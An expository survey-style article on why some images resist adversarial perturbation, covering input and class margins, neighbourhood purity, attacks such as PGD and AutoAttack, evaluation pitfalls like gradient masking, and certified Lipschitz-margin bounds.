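# Why some inputs resist adversarial perturbation: neighbouring labels, class margins and the robustness of single examples

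## What it means for an input to resist attack

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an input to change that answer. The subject grew out of work on image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe the earlier discovery that neural networks misclassify pictures that look to a person exactly like pictures the same networks get right. They also showed that an attacker needs little computation to make such pictures. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an attack that takes a single step of calculation per image caused errors on 87.15% of the test set.

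The same attack with the same allowance failed to change the label on the other 13% or so of images. The reason could lie in the images, the network or the attack. Two simple quantities might identify such images before an attack: how uniformly an image's nearest neighbours share its label, and how far the network's top class leads the runner-up.

### Perturbations, budgets and the input margin

A neural network classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two largest logits tie, so a small change to the input can change the predicted class.

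A CIFAR-10 photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input x has 3,072 entries, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to those entries, chosen to make the classifier change its answer. Two norms are common measures of the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

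An image may resist attack under one norm and be misclassified under another, because the norms allow different changes. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every entry has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common on the same images. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could change a single colour value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. Neither norm closely matches human vision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the set of changes within a norm limit as a threat model, "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

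For a single input, the natural measure of robustness is the input margin, the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. If ŷ(x) stands for the class the model picks, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) },

where inf, the greatest lower bound, means in effect the smallest size that works. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) adds the condition that x + δ must still be a valid image, with every entry between 0 and 1.

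Nobody can compute the margin d(x) exactly for deep networks in general. An attack that finds a successful perturbation of size 0.02 proves that the margin is at most 0.02, but a failed attack does not establish a lower bound. A certificate does, by proving that no change within a given budget can flip the label. A resistant input therefore has to be defined relative to an attack, as a correctly classified input that the attack cannot flip within a given budget. Every correctly classified input whose margin exceeds ε is resistant to all attacks with budget ε, but an input with a smaller margin may also survive a weak attack.

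### What robust accuracy leaves out

Most published results concern whole test sets. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget, and it follows directly from the input margins. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, set the radius of robustness r(x, y) of an input x with true label y to the input margin when the model is right and to 0 when it is wrong. (*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives misclassified inputs a negative margin instead.) With N test inputs,

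robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with r(x, y) > ε) / N.

In practice both sides of this equation are estimates, and they agree well. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the margin of every test image for a range of robust models. They calculated the share of images that were correctly classified with a margin above 8/255, and compared it with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 points for models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

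Robust accuracy gives the share of images that resist attack but does not identify them. Suppose that five correctly classified images have margins of 2, 5, 9, 12 and 30, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8 is 60%. A second model that gave the same five margins to the images in reverse order would also score 60%, but only one image would resist on both models. The figure also does not distinguish the image at 9, which barely survives, from the image at 30.

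Even the best current models resist attack on some images and not on others. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public RobustBench leaderboard classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. Of every hundred test images, about 75 resist the attack, 18 are classified correctly until attacked, and six are misclassified from the start. We can't tell from these two percentages which images the attack flips.

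Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, make the same complaint about the most fragile inputs. They chose 1% of a training set, picking images that seemed to lie close to the decision boundary, and gave each the false label of its runner-up class. After training the model against attacks, they took the images it had learned to classify under the false label and tried to push them back to the true one. They succeeded with 91.10% of these images at 8/255, while a conventional attack on ordinary, correctly classified inputs succeeded with 36.82%. Jung and Szyller built these cases to fail, so the higher figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, but it does show how much a selected group can differ from the average.

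### Features, neighbours and adversarial training

Checking whether an image's neighbours share its label requires a measure of distance between images. Distance between raw pixels works poorly, and *ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that nearest-neighbour classification of CIFAR-10 from pixels is poor. Distance between a network's feature representations works better. Each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, its feature representation at that layer, and training tends to bring images of one class closer together in that representation. All the complicated computation usually goes into producing h(x), the feature representation just before the output, and the logit for class k is then a weighted sum of the entries of h(x) plus a constant.

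K-nearest-neighbour voting classifies an image by finding the k training images closest to it in a feature space and choosing their most common label. Wang and colleagues attacked a classifier that does this at one or more hidden layers of a network and adds up each label's share of the votes across those layers. They measured closeness by distance or by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way.

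The network underneath was the product of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

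Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximum is an attack on one example, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to limit the loss under the worst allowed perturbation. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried.

Adversarial training also makes it useful to ask which individual inputs resist attack, because a robustly trained model has both vulnerable and resistant inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that on an undefended model with a robust accuracy near zero, every input lies close to the decision boundary and the margins may mean little.

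### The two indicators on one example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and truck) and its input is a photograph of a cat. In the feature space of one layer, 48 of the photograph's 50 nearest training images are cats. Its neighbourhood purity, the share of its nearest neighbours that have the same class, is 48/50, or 0.96. This figure depends on the layer and the number of neighbours, and it might well be 0.70 in another layer of the same network.

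The logits are 6.0 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck. The class margin is the lead of the top class over the runner-up, and different authors compute it on different scales. The logit margin is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 0.813, 0.181 and 0.005, so the probability margin is about 0.63. Work on text classifiers often uses the probability margin. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for instance, lists the class margin measured by model confidence among the simple ways to estimate how easily an attack will succeed.

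These two numbers don't always change together. If the truck logit rises from 1.0 to 4.5, the logit margin stays at 1.5, but the probability margin drops to about 0.54 because the third class now takes a larger share of the probability. Doubling all three original logits instead raises the logit margin to 3.0 and the probability margin to about 0.91. But if the model doubles its logits for every input, its answers, its decision boundary and the cat's input margin all stay the same. A logit margin of 3.0 on one model is therefore not evidence of more robustness than 1.5 on another, though the logit margin may rank inputs within one model.

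*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines the margin as the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues start from the logit of the predicted class. The two definitions agree whenever the model is right, as it is for every resistant input. When the model is wrong, the review's margin is negative.

The similarity gap is a class margin computed from an input's similarity to reference examples of each class instead of from logits. If the cat photograph has an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to its nearest cats and 0.68 to its nearest dogs, the gap is 0.12. The gap relies on training examples, as purity does, but measures a lead, like the logit margin. It can also differ between images with the same purity. Two images may each have 50 cats as their 50 nearest neighbours, while the nearest dog is far from one image and only just outside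 the 50 neighbours of the other.

### Two senses of "intrinsic robustness"

It is tempting to call an image that resists attack intrinsically robust, but the phrase has two meanings in the literature.

One sense of resistance is how hard a single example is to flip. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) measures this by the smallest perturbation that changes a given model's answer, which is the input margin. It then looks for "universally" robust examples, which resist attack on any model. This second step would justify the word "intrinsic", since a large margin on one model may be due to the model rather than the example.

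The other meaning concerns a whole distribution of data and the best robustness that any classifier could reach on it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define it as

1 − inf over classifiers f in a family F of AdvRisk(f),

where AdvRisk(f) is the probability that a random input has some point within distance ε that f gets wrong. They restrict F to classifiers with at least a set rate of ordinary error. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, because a classifier that is right everywhere has no errors for an attacker to reach. With it, the geometry of the data begins to matter: if the inputs are packed in such a way that any region holding 1% of them lies close to almost all the rest, every classifier with 1% error is vulnerable almost everywhere.

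Single-example robustness concerns why one cat photograph resists attack and another does not. The distribution-wide figure only limits how many inputs can resist at once, and even an exact limit would not identify which ones. Estimates of that limit have been loose so far. In most settings, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that the best trained models fell well short of it, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that estimates of this type miss the realistic limit because they ignore the labels.

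### Why a label does not flip

Suppose someone attacks the cat photograph at ε = 8/255 and the label stays "cat". The photograph may lie deep in its class, the model may be smooth around it, or the attack may have been too weak to find a perturbation that exists.

The depth explanation attributes an input's robustness to the input itself, which lies far from any border between classes. Giraudon and colleagues observe that even a perfect classifier divides the input space into regions, so some inputs must lie arbitrarily close to a border while others lie near the centre of a region. But an input far from the model's boundary is robust by definition, so depth can explain robustness only if it is measured some other way. The labels of nearby examples are an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues found purer neighbourhoods around the images on which their attack failed than around those on which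 it succeeded. However, they counted neighbours in a feature space computed by the model, so the purity they measured depends on the network as well as the image.

An input can resist attack because the model is smooth. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so a small L means a gentle slope. If the cat's logit is 1.5 higher than the dog's, and no perturbation within the budget can reduce that lead by more than 1.0, the label is safe. On a steeper model, where the lead can fall by 3.0, a lead of 1.5 doesn't guarantee safety. Robustness therefore depends on both the class margin and the local slope. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites the formal result that the margin divided by L gives a provably safe distance.

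An input may seem to resist attack only because the attack was weak. This explanation is the hardest to exclude because, as Mądry and colleagues concede, one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst case. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with neighbour voting at a middle layer, two older attacks left accuracy at 58.9% and 60.7%, but a new attack by Wang and colleagues reduced it to 35.1%. About a quarter of the test images had therefore looked resistant only because the earlier attacks were too weak. The stronger of two attacks can also fail on images that the weaker one breaks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that may change only a few pixels. Over its CIFAR-10 experiments, one attack broke 455 cases that the other missed, but missed 263 that the other broke.

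Some models make attacks fail more systematically, through gradient masking. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. When a model's gradients are masked, they mislead the attack, so it fails even though a successful perturbation exists. RobustBench warns that it is often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only make particular attacks fail.

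These explanations can be true at the same time, but they imply different results. If a photograph resists because it lies deep in its class, it should resist on many separately trained models. If it resists because one model is smooth, the attack should succeed on a less smooth model. If the attack was weak, a stronger one should succeed on the same model. A robustness certificate rules out a weak attack as the explanation, but it cannot distinguish depth from smoothness, because either can produce a large input margin.

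## Measuring the robustness of one example

Measuring the exact input margin of a photograph requires finding a perturbation that changes the label and proving that no smaller one does. A single successful attempt is enough to find the perturbation, but the proof has to cover every image closer to the photograph than the perturbed one, and there are far too many to check one by one.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, showed that deciding whether any perturbation within a budget flips the label is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which combine sums, multiplication by constants and the function max(x, 0). Such a network can compute any logical formula of true-or-false variables, so a fast method that worked on every network would also determine whether any such formula has a solution, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The result concerns the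 worst case, so the problem may still be easy for a particular photograph and network.

### Bracketing the input margin

Exact solvers exist for small networks. One of them, MIPVerify, treats each max(x, 0) in the network as a yes-or-no choice and searches the combinations until it proves which adversarial perturbation is smallest. Marro and Lombardi ran it on about 2,300 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, whereas robust CIFAR-10 networks often have tens of millions. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to prove an optimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of those from CIFAR-10.

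For larger networks, researchers bound the margin from below with a certificate and from above with a successful attack. Suppose a certificate proves that no change up to 3/255 flips the label of the cat photograph, and the best attack flips it at 11/255. We then know that the photograph is robust at a budget of 2/255 and vulnerable at 12/255. At the usual 8/255 it counts as resistant because no attack has succeeded there, but its true margin could be 5/255. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that failing to certify an input is as uninformative as failing to attack it, since it does not show that the input is vulnerable.

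On small networks, the upper bounds are close to the exact margins. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks plus random noise on each image and kept the nearest misclassified image they found. Its distance exceeded the exact margin by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. A linear fit from the attack distances to the exact margins explained more than 99% of the variance. An overestimate this consistent is acceptable when ranking inputs by robustness. Nobody can check directly whether the agreement extends to large networks, because their exact margins are unavailable. The small CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy on clean images.

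### Attacking at a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common attack. It looks for the image with the highest loss within a fixed budget. With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
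4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, and count a success if the label changes.

In symbols, one iteration is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where sign keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient and Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value stored as 100 may rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

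The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives the true class. For the cat photograph, with p(cat) = 0.813, the loss starts at 0.21. The label can flip only after p(cat) falls below 0.5, which means a loss above 0.69.

Whether an input resists attack depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and attacked them with 20 PGD steps from three random starts. A network trained against perturbations of 0.1 kept 72.98% accuracy at that budget but only 8.35% at 0.2, so about 65% of the test images resisted at the smaller budget but not at the larger one. For a network trained at 0.2, accuracy was 75.26% at 0.1 and 68.24% at 0.2, so only about 7% of the images resisted at the smaller budget alone.

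Durgule also recorded the whole path of the attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, to see whether the path is more informative than the outcome. The average loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, ending only 0.052 apart. This is unsurprising, because the attacks used a budget of 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by about two percentage points. Durgule instead compares the curves with the accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which differ by 60 points, and takes the mismatch as evidence that loss curves do not measure robustness.

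At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2, which was at least as robust. A steady gradient therefore doesn't indicate a robust model. Durgule found the step at which the label first flips more useful for telling the networks apart. That step number also gives each image a score, but the score depends on the step size and the starting point.

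### Searching for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack estimates the input margin by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The simplest version repeats PGD at different budgets. If it succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, the estimate is 6/255, which is only an upper bound on the margin.

Other minimum-norm attacks search more directly. The fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, treats the decision boundary near the current image as flat, moves the image towards it, and keeps the result close to the original. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted term that rewards misclassification. The loss associated with it is

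CW(x, y) = −z(y) + max over i ≠ y of z(i),

where z(i) is the logit of class i. For the cat photograph it equals −6.0 + 4.5 = −1.5, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. An attack using this loss pushes the class margin down until it passes zero, so a large logit margin means that the attack has further to go on this scale. How quickly the margin falls depends on the slope of the model.

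Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on 30 robust models, with 1,000 images per model. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The size of that perturbation determines whether the image counts as resistant at any given budget, and extra computation can only lower it. On one ImageNet model, at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and their largest selection of attacks left 15.5%, so nearly 5% of the images lost their resistant status with no change in the model or budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack did slightly better than their attacks at its usual budgets, by 0.2 points on average over 13 models.

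The choice of norm mattered more. The CIFAR-10 model that scored best over the whole range of ℓ∞ budgets kept 66.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 62.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Scionis and colleagues warn that the measured distances are unreliable for models that mask their gradients, because all the attacks in the pool follow gradients.

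Some researchers instead report the reciprocal of the margin, which *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) calls the attackability of an input. The paper applies this measure to models that score human-readable concepts and then classify from those scores, and it measures the size of the perturbation in the concept scores. Taking the reciprocal only reverses the ranking of the inputs, but it gives small margins much more weight in an average. Margins of 2 and 30 have reciprocals of 0.5 and about 0.03, so a few fragile inputs can dominate the mean. A small margin in concept scores also does not guarantee that a small change to the pixels can produce the same shift.

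### Combining attacks

PGD's results depend on its settings, and researchers testing their own defence may choose settings that happen to make the attack weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as resistant only if all four fail.

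Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best image found so far. One version uses cross-entropy and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form for a correctly classified input is

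DLR = −(top logit − second logit) / (top logit − third logit).

For the cat photograph, the DLR loss is −1.5/5.0 = −0.3. Doubling all the logits doubles the Carlini–Wagner loss but leaves DLR at −0.3. AutoAttack runs both the DLR version and FAB against each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The fourth component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

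Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks show how much resistance can depend on the attack. One network uses standard adversarial training, and another uses a defence by Pang and colleagues. The third, a k-winners-take-all network, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output changes abruptly as the input changes. The figures are accuracies in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

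| Network | Clean images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same accuracy. On the network by Pang and colleagues, one attack failed on nearly every correctly classified image, while two others each succeeded on all of them. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB did not flip any images, but Square Attack flipped most of them. Across 49 models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than ten percentage points lower in 13 cases.

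With good certificates, the gap between the lower bound they prove on robustness and the upper bound found by attacks can be very small. For one MNIST network, certificates prove a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. Only about 64 of the 10,000 test images are therefore neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked.

### Why attacks fail on vulnerable inputs

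Cross-entropy can mask gradients simply because a model is very confident. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

∇CE = (p(y) − 1) ∇z(y) + Σ over i ≠ y of p(i) ∇z(i).

When p(y) is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. If the cat photograph's logits were a hundred times larger, the dog's probability would be about e^(−150), which is too small to store at ordinary precision. The computed gradient would be exactly zero and PGD would stay where it started, even though the decision boundary would be unchanged. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

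Inputs with the largest logit margins have the smallest cross-entropy gradients, so a weak attack may fail on them even if they are no further from the decision boundary than other inputs. High confidence can thus create a misleading link between class margin and resistance. A loss such as the difference of logits ratio (DLR) largely avoids this problem.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six signs that an attack has malfunctioned. A program can check each one on a single input.

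| Sign | What the program checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | Approximate the troublesome component by one with a gradient |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 points very near the input | Average the loss over many random copies |
| Discarded success | The attack passes a misclassified image but returns another | Keep the best image found |
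| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the real model in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The last sign is the easiest to interpret. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the cat photograph with a photograph of a dog, so a successful perturbation exists and the attack failed to find it.

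Pintor and colleagues applied these checks to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy under the original attacks, but no more than 9% under the repaired ones. One original evaluation used only ten PGD steps, and with 100 steps the accuracy fell from 48% to zero. The k-winners-take-all defence fell from 67% to 9% when the attack averaged its loss over 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. The two versions of Auto-PGD left it at 35% and 28%, so an automatic attack cannot replace one adapted to the defence.

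Attacks with 100 PGD steps on a standard network and an adversarially trained one showed none of the six signs of failure. But on six other robust models, unlimited Auto-PGD attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images checked, depending on the model. Even on well-regarded models, some images may look resistant only because the search got stuck. A study of resistant inputs could exclude such images, though an attack that shows none of the six signs may still be too weak.

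### Planting a perturbation to test the attack

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test an attack by building a problem in which a successful perturbation must exist and checking whether the attack finds it.

For each test image, they sample some points well inside the perturbation budget and others at its very edge. They keep every layer of the network except the last, which they replace with a new linear classifier trained to separate the inner points from the edge points. If it separates them perfectly, every edge point is a successful perturbation of the original image. They then run the attack being tested on the new classifier, and it passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also try random guessing, since a test that guessing can pass is weak evidence about the attack.

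The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. One attack scored 0.04, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to find a programming error that let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but used the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an attack to be trustworthy. Because the test builds a new classifier around each image, it could also help to check a claim that a single input is resistant. If the attack failed to find the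 planted perturbation, that would be a reason to distrust it on that input.

### Random noise and the worst case

Random noise rarely finds the perturbations that an attack finds, so counting how often noise changes an image's label can overstate the image's robustness, though it would take much less computation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared noise with attacks on networks that each separate one pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, a gradient-based attack changed the labels of 90% of the test images. For each image whose label changed, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations, at several multiples of the size of the successful attack. At up to twice that size, only 0.17% of these images changed label even once. The figure was 2.57% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. On an ImageNet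 network with a thousand classes, noise of up to ten times the size changed the labels of only 2.5% of the images vulnerable to the attack.

The explanation is the number of dimensions. If the boundary near an image is flat, only movement straight towards it brings the image closer to it. A random perturbation of length r in n dimensions typically moves the image only about r/√n in any one direction. For a CIFAR-10 image √n is about 55, so noise twice as long as the margin typically covers less than 4% of the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Their own result at ten times the size is much higher than it would be with a flat boundary, so either the real boundaries curve or the attack missed smaller perturbations.

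Testing with random noise can even make the less robust model look more robust. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 93.49% of images correctly after random noise but none after a PGD attack. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 87.24% with noise and 47.19% under PGD.

### Scores that need no attack

Pu and colleagues use random noise to score the robustness of single inputs, in a measure called the neuron cover change rate (NCCR). They record the output of every neuron for an image, add a small random perturbation, and measure how much the outputs change. A low score is meant to indicate robustness, even when the noise leaves the label unchanged. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, standard networks had clearly higher scores than adversarially trained ones, so NCCR detects a difference that accuracy under noise misses. But each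 comparison involved only three networks.

The evidence for single images is weaker. Pu and colleagues compared clean images with attacked versions, which tend to lie near the decision boundary and should therefore be fragile. The attacked images had higher scores overall, but the two groups overlapped. Pu and colleagues concede that the plain distance is unsuitable for modelling robustness, and they train a separate classifier on the neuron changes to detect attacks. Telling attacked images from clean ones is also easier than ranking clean images by their margins. The score is not directly connected to the margin, because it measures the response to random directions and does not take into account how far the top class leads.

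Probabilistic robustness replaces the question of whether any successful perturbation exists with the question of how common such perturbations are. Mu and Lim describe the usual definition: an input passes if at most a share κ of its neighbours within the budget, drawn uniformly at random, get the wrong label. Sampling can support such a claim. If 10,000 random neighbours of the cat photograph all keep the label "cat", one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all its neighbours lose it. But an attacker needs only one of those, and in thousands of dimensions a very small share of the neighbours can include one that a gradient leads to easily. (Randomised smoothing does obtain certificates from random noise, but for a different classifier, one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input.)

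Mu and Lim object that κ is arbitrary and that statements about the probability of a probability are hard to interpret. They propose tower robustness, which uses hypothesis testing to estimate how likely a model is to fail under perturbation. A more precise estimate helps when disturbances are random, as with sensor noise, but it cannot put a lower bound on the input margin, because a successful perturbation can lie very near the image even when the probability of failure is close to zero.

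## What margins and neighbours guarantee in theory

A lower bound on the input margin depends on how far the top class leads and how quickly a perturbation can reduce that lead. For a linear classifier, both are easy to calculate and the bound is exact. For a network, the lead is just as easy to calculate, but how quickly it can fall is harder to work out.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes each logit directly from the input, as a weighted sum plus a constant: z(j) = w(j) · x + b(j). If it picks class c, the lead over class j is z(c) − z(j). A perturbation δ changes this lead by (w(c) − w(j)) · δ, and the label can flip to j only if δ cancels the whole lead. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do:

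|(w(c) − w(j)) · δ| ≤ ‖w(c) − w(j)‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values. Some perturbation always reaches the limit, so the input margin is exactly

d(x) = min over j ≠ c of [z(c) − z(j)] / ‖w(c) − w(j)‖q.

For an input with two entries, a cat score that leads the dog score by 1.5 and a weight difference of (3, 4), the ℓ2 margin is 1.5/5 = 0.3 and the ℓ∞ margin is 1.5/7, or about 0.21. The gap between the two margins grows with the number of entries. With the same lead, 3,072 entries and a weight difference of 0.01 in each, the ℓ2 margin is about 2.7, but the ℓ∞ margin is 0.049, or about 12/255. The ℓ∞ margin is much smaller because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every entry by the full budget, and thousands of small effects add up.

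The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up class. The cat photograph's lead over "truck" is 5.0, but if the cat and truck weights differ by a vector of length 25, the truck boundary is 0.2 away, closer than the dog boundary at 0.3. In a linear classifier with two classes, the logit margin ranks inputs perfectly by their distance to the boundary, because every margin is divided by the same number to get the distance. With more classes, it does so if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues assume this for the last layer of a network, so that they can use the logit margin to measure distance to the boundary in feature space.

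### Dividing the lead by a slope

In a network the weights that matter change from point to point. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, extend the linear formula by following the lead along the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change in the lead is the accumulated effect of its gradient, ∇z(c) − ∇z(j), along that line. If the dual norm of this gradient never exceeds L(j, R) within distance R of the input, a perturbation no larger than R can reduce the lead by at most L(j, R) times its size. Therefore

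d(x) ≥ min { R, min over j ≠ c of [z(c) − z(j)] / L(j, R) }.

The bound includes R because the limit on the slope holds only within distance R of the input. A larger R allows a larger guarantee, but the slope may be steeper in parts of the wider ball. Suppose the slope of the cat's lead over the dog is at most 5 within a distance of 0.2, at most 6 within 0.25 and at most 10 within 0.4. These choices of R guarantee radii of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.15, so 0.25 is the best of the three. Hein and Andriushchenko find the best R by binary search. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so R can be as large as we like and the bound becomes the exact formula.

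The guarantees are based on a local slope because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat inside each class and change sharply between classes. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space would reflect only the sharp transitions. On networks with one hidden layer, the local guarantees were up to eight times larger than those from a global constant.

A global constant has the advantage that one calculation serves every input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculate an upper limit L on how far the whole vector of logits can move per unit of ℓ2 perturbation, and prove that

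d(x) ≥ (logit margin) / (√2 L).

The factor of √2 comes from the worst case. If the logit vector moves a distance of L‖δ‖, the top logit can fall by L‖δ‖/√2 while another rises by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖.

Finding the true Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so Tsuzuku and colleagues bound it by multiplying the constants of successive layers. The product is usually too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. On a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the median guaranteed radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation found by an attack was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimated where the looseness came from:

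| Step in the bound | Ordinary training | Training for a large certified margin |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated constant instead of the true global one | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global slope instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local slope instead of the attack distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

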